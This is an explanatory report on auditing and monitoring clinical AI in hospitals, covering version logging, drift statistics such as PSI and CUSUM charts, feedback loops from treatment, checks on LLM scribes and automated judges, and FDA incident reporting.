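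PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running imaging AI inside a hospital, logs the input, output, time and model version for every run, along with what the clinician did with the result. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian hospitals. The platform checks the hospital's image archive about once a minute, sends suitable new scans to the right models and writes the results back to the archive in DICOM.

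The log also records scans on which a model did not run. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) received 607 jobs from 413 examinations between 6 June and 22 July 2026. Of these jobs, 92 failed, all because the examination contained no images of the type the model needed. Staff can see the reason beside each patient's entry.

By the end of a six-month period, clinicians at the institute were consulting a model's result in about 110 procedures a month. The platform processed roughly 260 examinations a month in the summer, so most results probably went unopened. A log of who opened each result could therefore take a large share of patients off the urgent list in a look-back.

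Clinicians' opinions are harder to collect than data on their clicks. They rated only 14.9% of the reports that the models returned over 13 weeks. Of the 638 ratings, 78% were positive, but clinicians reviewed flagged or disputed cases more often than others, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. In 19 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians reported that the software had used the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. Such errors are hard to investigate without a record of the input.

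The team also found that the same model gave different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common software library, because some versions process images differently. The team now ships each model in a sealed package with all its supporting software and ten test examinations. Before use, a hospital runs the model on these examinations to confirm that it gets the same results as the developers. A trace record should therefore identify the whole package, not just the model's version number.

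Kadoury and colleagues built PACS-AI, and most of their figures come from one hospital. Four of the six sites mainly use the platform to analyse past scans. Each site also needs powerful graphics processors and its own connection to the archive, and the team found daily operation harder than the work on the models. PACS-AI shows that detailed logging is feasible at a specialist heart centre with its own AI researchers. A small hospital would probably depend on its suppliers for such logging.

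### Chatbots outside the record

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (11 June 2026) found that the VA had no way to identify the records that staff had created with these tools.

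The VA also could not measure how often staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors had to rely on indirect signs. An online forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days. Staff had uploaded 135 prompts to a shared library, 79 of them clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care.

The inspectors then searched the system that staff use to report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. The tools may have played no part in any reported incident, but the system also had no category for AI, and a safety manager may file a report according to what happened to the patient. If a chatbot's summary left out a blood thinner and the patient bled, the report might appear under medication errors. The official responsible for AI at the VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors, "It's very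 tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

The VA classed its AI scribe as "high-impact", which requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not class the chat tools this way, although most of the clinical prompts in the library did much the same job as the scribe. The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools write new text that can go straight into a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

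The leaders were also responding to federal guidance that told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. One leader described an aim to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is sensible when a doctor wants help with a meeting agenda, since the doctor can judge the result and nobody else depends on it, but it works badly for clinical notes because no individual doctor can see a pattern of errors across many hospitals.

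The review describes a risk and does not report that any patient was harmed. But the VA had no way of tracing AI-written notes, so it could not have shown that no patient was harmed. It has accepted the recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to finish the work by April 2027. It plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which will help only if the person filing a report knows that AI was involved. A tag added automatically when the text enters the record would not depend on what that person knows.

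The VA chose these tools and could add tags or logs to them. But if a doctor types a case into a public chatbot on a personal phone and copies the answer into a note, the hospital has no log of it. Offering staff an approved tool inside the record system that logs its own use may reduce this problem more than a ban that nobody can enforce.

### Other breaks in the trail

A clinician may copy text from an AI-drafted note into later notes. Suppose an AI scribe wrongly records that a man has no allergies, and doctors paste the sentence into his next four notes. The tag marking the text as AI-drafted stays with the original, so the copies appear to be the doctors' own work. Correcting the first note leaves the other four unchanged. If the hospital kept the scribe's original output, it could search the man's later notes for the same wording, though it would miss any copy a doctor had rephrased.

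An outside company may change a model without telling the hospital. For example, the supplier of an AI scribe may rent its language model from an AI developer and request it by a general name. The developer can then assign that name to a newer model, while the hospital's log still shows the same version of the scribe. To guard against this, the supplier can request a fixed version of the model, record the exact version that produced each answer and promise in its contract to announce changes. A hospital can also run the same few test cases every day, which may reveal unannounced changes.

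A tool can also gain features without changing its name. When the VA's inspectors did their review, neither chat tool could search the web, but the VA later reported that Copilot Chat could. Summaries it produced before and after the change may draw on different information.

Deleting a log too early can also make it impossible to tell which patients an AI system affected. A doctor may not discover until January that a nodule missed the previous March was cancer, and by then a supplier that keeps logs for 90 days will have deleted the record. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs, but the useful period depends on how long the harm takes to appear. For a sepsis alarm, most harm appears within days. In Sweden's breast screening trial, researchers counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a mammogram. If the supplier holds the only copy, the log may also disappear when the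 contract ends.

### Privacy limits

Keeping every record forever would also put patients' privacy at risk. HL7 warns that prompts can contain sensitive patient data. An AI scribe's recordings might include a woman telling her GP about violence at home, and a leak could put her in danger.

Hospitals can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. The patient's number, the time, the version and a link to the note take little space and reveal fairly little, so a hospital could keep them for years. It could delete the audio after a few weeks, once the doctor has checked the note and an auditor has compared a sample of notes with the recordings. If a version were found to be faulty a year later, the hospital could identify the patients whose notes came from it, but could not tell which of those notes were wrong.

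The PACS-AI team's assessment under Québec's health privacy law produced seven practices for each hospital. They include keeping the platform on the hospital's own computers, logging who looked at what and why, and deciding in advance when to destroy data. The assessment found no structural obstacle to complying with the law. But the platform never sends data out of the hospital, so this finding is of little use for judging products that send recordings to an outside company.

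A detailed log also records how staff work. It can show that a nurse dismissed an alert in two seconds, or that one doctor rarely opens the AI's results. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns against letting documentation become indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. Staff who fear that managers will use the log to discipline them may turn to tools that don't keep one. Limiting access to people investigating a fault or an injury would preserve most of the log's value.

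### Telling patients

Patients say they want to know when AI is involved in their care. In a nationally representative US survey, 62.7% called being told very important, according to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*. In a single-centre survey about medical imaging, 90.3% supported disclosure and 91.1% wanted to be able to opt out. These figures may overstate how much patients would use the information, since saying yes in a survey takes little effort.

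Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, says that besides being notified, patients want clear accountability and AI that supports clinicians without replacing them, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British commission on AI regulation, of which Hughes is deputy chair, found broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about its use.

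Some American states require providers to tell patients about the use of AI. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires messages about a patient's health written by generative AI to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires providers who use AI in a patient's care to tell the patient by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. In Québec, the PACS-AI team's practices include declaring the use of AI in the consent form for the scan.

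None of these notices would help a hospital much in a look-back. A notice given before treatment can't include the software's output, which doesn't exist yet, and it need not name the version. Under the California law, a patient whose doctor reviewed an AI-drafted letter may get no notice, so the lack of one doesn't rule out AI involvement. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, points out that an AI label alone gives little indication of whether the content is accurate. It treats records of how an answer was produced, and of later corrections, as separate needs.

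If patients can opt out, notifying them about AI also depends on tracing, because the hospital must be able to show that it respected their choice. PACS-AI can use a patient's consent as one of its rules for choosing which models receive a scan, but a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor opens in another window has no such rule.

With a full trace, a hospital can give patients more useful information. In the lung example, it could phone the 66 patients, explain which scan it was re-reading and why, and give each an answer within days. It would be harder to decide what to tell the other 384 people whose scans from the faulty scanner went through version 4.2. They are probably no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software, and a letter would frighten some of them. But if the surveys are right, most would want to be told.

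## Detecting a fall in performance after release

A hospital can identify the patients affected by a faulty update only after somebody notices the fault, which usually takes regular measurement. Suppose a sepsis alarm had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% when it was installed in an emergency department that sees 100 patients a day, one of whom has sepsis.

### The monitoring loop

Before switching the alarm on, the hospital runs it silently in shadow mode. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports that researchers at Stanford did this with twelve models in their hospital's Epic record system, and that performance on live patients differed from the estimates made on past records. A common reason for such differences is that past records may include blood results that would have arrived too late for a live prediction.

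The shadow period also gives the hospital a baseline for comparing later months. The hospital should settle its definition of sepsis then, because the accuracy figures depend on it. The shadow period is also the last time staff can measure the alarm without their own responses affecting the result.

Once the alarm is live, the hospital repeats the same measurements at regular intervals and compares them with a threshold it chose in advance. If a measurement crosses the threshold, the hospital investigates, and it should usually check the data feed first. If the laboratory renames a test, for example, the model may stop receiving the results, and its scores can change as much as they would if the patients had changed.

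*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of BEACON, a model that the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern uses to warn of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians had complained about alarms just after admission. Logs from 212 admissions showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates whether or not the patient later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

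The logs also showed that predicted risk was lower when laboratory results were older, a fault nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake a score that fell because the data were old for a sign of improvement. Tests before release had found only a minor effect because the developers had left out the times when key measurements were missing.

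When a model's performance falls, the hospital must correct the model or withdraw it. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with the smallest correction, which is to adjust the overall level and spread of the predicted risks, and retraining the model only if that fails. After any correction, the hospital needs a new baseline for monitoring.

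Some falls in performance need no correction. At Mount Sinai in New York, a model that predicts missed appointments had an AUC of 0.646 on normal days. Noori and colleagues found that this fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather. Retraining the model on a month of storms could make it worse for the rest of the year.

### Inputs, alerts and accuracy

The hospital can check the alarm's inputs on the day they arrive. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides patients into bins and compares the share in each bin now (a, for actual) with the share at baseline (e, for expected):

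PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

If the hospital starts taking blood less often, the calculation might look like this.

| Time since last blood test | Baseline share (e) | Share this month (a) | (a − e) · ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| 6 to 24 hours | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 24 hours, or no test | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The index is about 0.14. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a large change. The rule ignores the number of patients, which matters in a small hospital. With ten bins and only 100 patients, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09.

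Images have no obvious bins for measuring drift. CheXstray, a tool for chest X-rays, combines information about the scan, the model's predictions and a numerical summary of the image into a single drift score, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

A change in inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse. An alarm for patient deterioration may stay just as accurate when its patients are younger than before. It can also fail when its inputs haven't changed, for instance if a new treatment changes which patients deteriorate.

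The main output to watch is the alert rate:

alert rate = patients flagged ÷ patients scored

The number of alerts is available immediately, and it would have shown the surge in Epic sepsis alerts in 2020. But it is almost useless for detecting a rise in missed cases of a rare illness. In a 30-day month, the example alarm scores 3,000 patients and flags 27 of the 30 with sepsis and 297 of the others, or 324 in all. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it flags 321, but chance alone often changes the monthly total by 30 or more.

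Real patients vary more than this calculation assumes. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software silently in London and found that the women being screened differed substantially from week to week, which they said would make drift hard to detect.

To measure performance itself, the hospital needs to know who was ill:

sensitivity = ill patients flagged ÷ all ill patients

A simple check on calibration uses the same diagnoses:

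calibration ratio = patients who had the event ÷ sum of the predicted risks

If 1,000 patients have predicted risks that add up to 50 and 25 of them have the event, the ratio of actual to predicted events is 0.5, so the predicted risks are on average twice as high as they should be. The ratio can be 1 even when the model is wrong for some groups, because overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others. At Mount Sinai, the appointments model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would not come, and 58.5% did not. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of its predictions, so they barely affected the overall figure.

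The calibration slope can catch some of these errors. Statisticians convert each predicted risk to the logarithm of its odds and fit a line relating it to what happened:

log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × log-odds predicted

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With a slope below 1, the predictions are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has a true risk of 73%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% has a true risk of 11%.

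Some methods try to estimate a tool's reliability before any diagnosis is available. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers at the university measured how often a tool that looks for brain bleeds agreed with five other models reading the same scans. When the tool and the models disagree, a radiologist knows to look at the scan more closely, but agreement doesn't prove that the tool is right.

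### Four systems followed for up to two years

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. The models, their thresholds and their intended uses did not change during that time. The table gives results from validation before release, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

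| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Wait for diagnosis or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

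In the first six months, the AUC of systems A and B fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital monitoring only AUC would have seen little reason to act, although the predicted risks were already wrong. System D had a larger early fall in AUC than the others.

Kopanitsa also looked for signals that would have given an earlier warning. The share of missing inputs had the clearest link with poor calibration in systems A and B, while changes in patients' age, sex and other characteristics had almost no link with it in any system. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending blood results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count missing inputs when the model makes its prediction, which in systems C and D is weeks before it learns the outcome.

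The study covers one organisation and does not name the products. It left out systems whose makers often retrained them or changed their thresholds, so it shows what happens to software that is left largely unchanged. Kopanitsa analysed the data afterwards, so the study doesn't show that a team monitoring missing inputs would have acted in time. It also can't show that missing data caused the decline.

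Performance does not always fall after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that a COVID-19 diagnostic tool kept an AUC of about 0.70 for 19 weeks after release, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited.

### How many cases a hospital needs

Sensitivity depends only on ill patients, so a hospital with few of them learns slowly. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its alarm has fallen from 90% sensitivity to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

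n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The value 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% significance level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. Among 69 septic patients, an alarm with 90% sensitivity would miss about 7, and one with 80% sensitivity would miss about 14.

If 1% of patients have sepsis, finding 69 cases takes about 6,900 patients. At 100 patients a day, that is 69 days, plus the wait for diagnoses. By then the alarm has missed about seven more patients than it would have before its performance fell. A smaller fall, to 85%, would take 253 cases to detect, or more than eight months. On a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, 69 cases would take a week at the same number of patients a day.

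Detecting a fall in performance takes much longer in breast screening. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, about 8 women per 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or a doctor diagnosed later, so finding 69 cancers would mean screening about 8,600 women. Some of the cancers that screening missed would not be diagnosed for two years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that methods which need confirmed diagnoses suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

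Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results could have 69 septic patients in a week. However, the pooled average could hide a problem at one hospital. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that sharing data is difficult because hospitals and companies keep it in separate systems.

The more often a hospital repeats the test, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Monthly testing at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common method, which repeats a 5% test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

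### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by adding up the evidence as it arrives. After each confirmed case, the hospital updates a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w(t))

Here t counts the cases and w(t) is the weight of the latest one. For detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of cases caught, a missed case has a weight of ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, because the weakened alarm is twice as likely to miss a case. A caught case has a weight of ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, so about six catches cancel one miss.

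If the score starts at zero, a miss raises it to 0.69, a catch lowers it to 0.58, and two more misses raise it to 1.27 and then 1.96. Another miss would push it above a threshold of 2. The score can't go below zero, so a good year doesn't offset a later bad month.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The figures below are approximate and follow from these weights.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 80% |
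|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 cases (6 months) | 32 cases (1 month) |
| 4 | 1,800 cases (5 years) | 75 cases (11 weeks) |

The times in brackets assume one septic patient a day. A threshold of 4 leads to nearly two fewer needless investigations a year than a threshold of 2, but each real fall takes six weeks longer to detect, and the alarm misses about four more patients in that time. A hospital that can investigate in an afternoon should probably choose 2, but a threshold of 4 may be safer if an investigation requires switching off the alarm for a fortnight.

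The same chart works for a quantity such as the daily alert rate. The weight is then the day's value minus its normal value, minus a small allowance for ordinary variation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual settings as an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four.

*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing how clinical risk models perform in different groups of patients, tested higher thresholds in 48 simulated runs, each containing one deliberate shift. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart detected 38 shifts instead of 41, and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. The higher threshold seems worthwhile in that test, although even the lower one missed seven shifts.

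Small patient numbers can also trigger a warning on a monitoring chart. Noori and colleagues used such a chart to track the gap in BEACON's accuracy between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The charted value briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning threshold of 0.225, and then fell back. The researchers think the cause was probably the small number of patients in some periods.

A chart designed to detect a fall of one size is slower to detect falls of other sizes. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which uses data from the Dutch register of joint replacements, warns that a wrong guess about the size of the change can cause false alarms and long delays. It proposes a chart that estimates that size from the data.

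### When a useful alert looks wrong

Methods that judge an alarm's predictions by patients' outcomes can underestimate its accuracy when the alarm leads to effective treatment. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. The hospital's records then show that 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, a positive predictive value of 20%, although the alarm was right about 40%.

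Effective treatment can also lower an alarm's measured sensitivity. If 50 patients would deteriorate without treatment and the alarm flags 40 of them, its true sensitivity is 80%. If treatment then prevents deterioration in 20 of the flagged patients, the records will include only 30 patients who deteriorated, 20 of whom were flagged, and the measured sensitivity will be 67%. A CUSUM chart could therefore signal a decline in the alarm's performance because the treatment worked.

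It is more dangerous when measured performance rises because care has got worse. If tired nurses stop responding to the alarm, all 40 patients deteriorate and the measured predictive value doubles from 20% to 40%. Retraining can also do harm, because the new data include patients who looked very ill but recovered because they were treated. A model trained on these patients may give a similar patient a low score, and the doctor may then not treat that patient in time.

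Some of the decline that Kopanitsa reports may have occurred because alerts led to treatment that prevented the predicted outcomes. Prompt treatment of patients with high predicted risks would lower the calibration slope, and the slope fell most in systems A and B, the two that prompt urgent action. However, deterioration and sepsis remained about as common as before, which would be surprising if the alerts had prevented many cases.

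Alerts can also generate evidence that supports them. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulation alarms, compared with 60% at other times. BEACON uses lactate results to predict risk, so its alarms can change its later inputs. Noori and colleagues point out that doctors may instead have ordered the tests because they themselves saw the patient getting worse.

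When software checks scans for existing disease such as cancer, doctors mostly order biopsies for patients with suspicious results. If nobody investigates the patients with clear results, the hospital never learns about many of the cases the software missed, and the measured sensitivity is too high. Statisticians call this verification bias.

### Measuring accuracy despite treatment

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, several of whom work for the FDA, compared ways to correct for the effect of treatment. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to the prediction by booking a follow-up appointment within five days.

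The most reliable remedy is to randomise. If a hospital randomly leaves 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated, about 8 of them will deteriorate, which recovers the true figure of 40%. But treatment would have saved four of them. An estimate from only 20 patients is also rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Randomising may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment that might make little difference, but not for antibiotics in sepsis. A hospital could randomise only patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where the benefit of an alert is least certain, but it would then learn little about patients with high scores.

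Another approach uses doctors' usual treatment decisions. Some flagged patients will go untreated, and the hospital can give these patients more weight in the analysis to represent similar patients who were treated. No patient loses treatment for the sake of the measurement. However, the hospital has to study how doctors respond to the software before monitoring starts, and the records must contain every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The method also becomes harder to use as the software improves, because doctors who trust it leave few flagged patients untreated.

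Feng and colleagues' third method compares predicted and actual outcomes among patients who received the same care. This avoids the weighting but requires a model that predicts the risk both with and without treatment, and many alarms give only one score. The result is also harder to interpret than a familiar accuracy figure, since it shows that some group's predictions are too extreme.

In the simulations, performance fell suddenly after the 500th patient. The third method was consistently the quickest to detect the fall among those that corrected for treatment. The uncorrected chart was erratic. It was the fastest of all when the change affected everyone, partly because the measured predictive value had already dropped when the software went live, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Randomising did not always speed up detection, because it left fewer untreated patients for the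 chart to use. The simulations assumed that the records contained everything relevant to the doctors' choices, which no hospital can check.

Newer work offers more options, but they still have drawbacks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews hold-out sets, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. It notes that these are hard to arrange for models that predict readmission or death. It also describes CheckerBoard, a method that detects drift and tries to determine whether the model itself caused it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test on a set number of cases to find out whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital could repeat this test over time. A positive result would indicate that the hospital's accuracy figures are biased, but the hospital would still have to work out by how much.

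### Monitoring language models

Later diagnoses will not show whether an AI scribe's note was good, and the model behind the scribe may change while keeping the same name. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

Tests of language models on medical tasks show similar changes. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes a test in which GPT-4 used interviews to judge what had happened to patients in a trial. Its agreement with the reference answers differed significantly between tests in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports how three chatbots answered the same 12 cases in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini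 changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes for the worse. Chatbots can answer the same question differently within minutes, so model updates may not explain all of these changes.

Developers and hospitals each see part of the problem. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers track drift and stability while hospitals check how safely the product works in practice.

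Rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update can catch the return of a known fault, such as omitting drug allergies. It gives a poor estimate of how often rare errors occur, because a model that passes all 300 cases in a set could still fail on up to about 1% of similar ones. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) add in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that fixed cases can't show how a system handles its current patients.

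A hospital can also ask a model the same question several times during routine use and compare the answers. In San Diego, a language model uses patients' records to answer questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether the patient was pregnant and 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. Low agreement can show staff which answers to check, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

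Clinicians have to read a random sample of the output and a separate sample of high-risk cases, such as notes that mention a blood thinner. They find serious errors quickly in the high-risk sample, but they need the random sample to estimate how common errors are overall.

One company's AI scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, so companies also run automated graders, which researchers call judges, on live output. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes. Clinicians read 100 flagged notes and find serious errors in 60, then read 100 unflagged notes and find serious errors in 2. That suggests about 300 notes with serious errors among those flagged and 190 among the rest, so the judge catches about 61% of them. If clinicians had read only flagged notes, they could not have estimated how many the judge missed.

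The estimate of 190 is very uncertain because it rests on two notes. The true number could plausibly be between about 50 and 670, so the judge could be catching anywhere from 31% to 85% of the bad notes. Reading more unflagged notes is tedious, since nearly all of them are fine, but it is the only way to narrow the range. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise hiding the judge's verdict from the people reading the notes so that it can't influence them.

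### What automated judges miss

LLM judges are especially bad at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of judge on 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

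Rewording the instructions and taking votes among judges helped little. The software performed better when it listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. The better of two versions still detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. The other detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, but it named the missing fact. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a further reason to keep human reviewers.

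The researchers created these errors deliberately, so the results don't show how often judges fail on real notes. In a companion study of three commercial scribes, the same team found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The figure was 24.8% when they excluded invented identity details and dates, which a real record system would usually have filled in.

A judge's rate of agreement with clinicians can be misleading. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones still agrees with clinicians on 90 notes, even though it misses every unsafe one. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of software for children's care in which judges, when asked only for a pass or fail, approved 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

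Judges can also make the product worse. If a company keeps whichever version of its scribe scores highest, and the judge does not detect missing instructions, the company may choose a version that leaves out more of them despite its higher scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians compare old and new versions on cases not used during development, without knowing which version wrote which note.

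### When the judge changes

An automated judge can drift as well, since it usually runs on a language model that its developer updates. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in the companion study by Fox and colleagues, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw such a jump on its dashboard might wrongly conclude that its scribe had become much less accurate.

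When an AI model is used as a judge to score text, a newer version is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement between successive versions of the model MiniMax, while a larger version of another model, Qwen3, did much better than the smallest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gave neighbouring versions of three model families the same texts, so any difference in their scores came from the judges.

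Li uses a fixed set of examples to work out whether the system or the judge has changed. People grade the examples before monitoring begins, and the current judge keeps regrading them. The examples never change, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. If scores fall on new output but stay the same on the fixed examples, the product or its users have probably changed.

In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second set of data. The method limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the team checks. Li's data were not medical. The team must also check the fixed examples often enough to detect a change in the judge before the main monitor attributes that change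 to the product.

The fixed examples also become less useful as patients change. A judge may score last year's notes as before but fail on notes from a new children's clinic. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend combining the fixed examples with clinicians' reviews of new notes. They also propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians and the judge disagree, but they have not tested it. If the chart raises an alarm, the hospital should be careful about switching off the judge, because it may be stopping unsafe notes from reaching the record.

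## Incident reports, recalls and hospitals' capacity to monitor

A hospital that checks its sepsis alarm's performance every month may notice a decline, but a regulator usually has to wait until somebody reports a harm. US law requires makers, importers and hospitals to report certain events involving medical devices, and health professionals can report them voluntarily. A maker must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. The reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE.

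### How a missed cancer goes unreported

Suppose a man's chest scan shows a small cancer, but the AI software reports no nodule and a radiologist signs the scan off as clear. Several things have to happen before the FDA learns of the error.

An error can be reported only if somebody notices it. If the software marks a harmless blood vessel as a nodule, the radiologist can see the mistake within a minute. A missed nodule can go unnoticed until the patient falls ill, perhaps months later and at another hospital, where the doctors may never open the original scan.

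Somebody then has to suspect the software. A doctor who does open the old scan finds a report signed by a radiologist, and will probably blame the radiologist or decide that the cancer was too small to see. The software's result may not be in the record.

Even a doctor who suspects a software error may not report it. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but not a malfunction that hurt nobody. If the software misses a cancer and a second radiologist spots it in time, the hospital has no legal duty to report the error. Staff may also fear blame. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth among this year's top patient safety concerns.

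The report must also identify the product and the version that was running, which a hospital without an AI log may not know.

Some faults can't show up in a report about one patient. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the software may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are badly wrong, but someone would have to look at all 100 to find out. The paper adds that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and few people would think to report that as a malfunction.

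AI scribes and general chatbots mostly fall outside device law, so these reporting duties don't cover them. Other reporting systems may also miss problems with these tools. The US veterans' health system receives 180,000 safety reports a year and found that none mentioned AI.

### The reports in the FDA's database

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports in MAUDE. Of the reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

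A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but in its table the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%.

These two products may dominate the reports because their users can check the answer. A person with diabetes who gets an odd reading can test again within a minute, and a laboratory can identify a microbe by another method. By contrast, software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans had two reports in the whole dataset, though it probably made more serious mistakes than that.

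Reports about AI devices were also less complete than reports about devices in general.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
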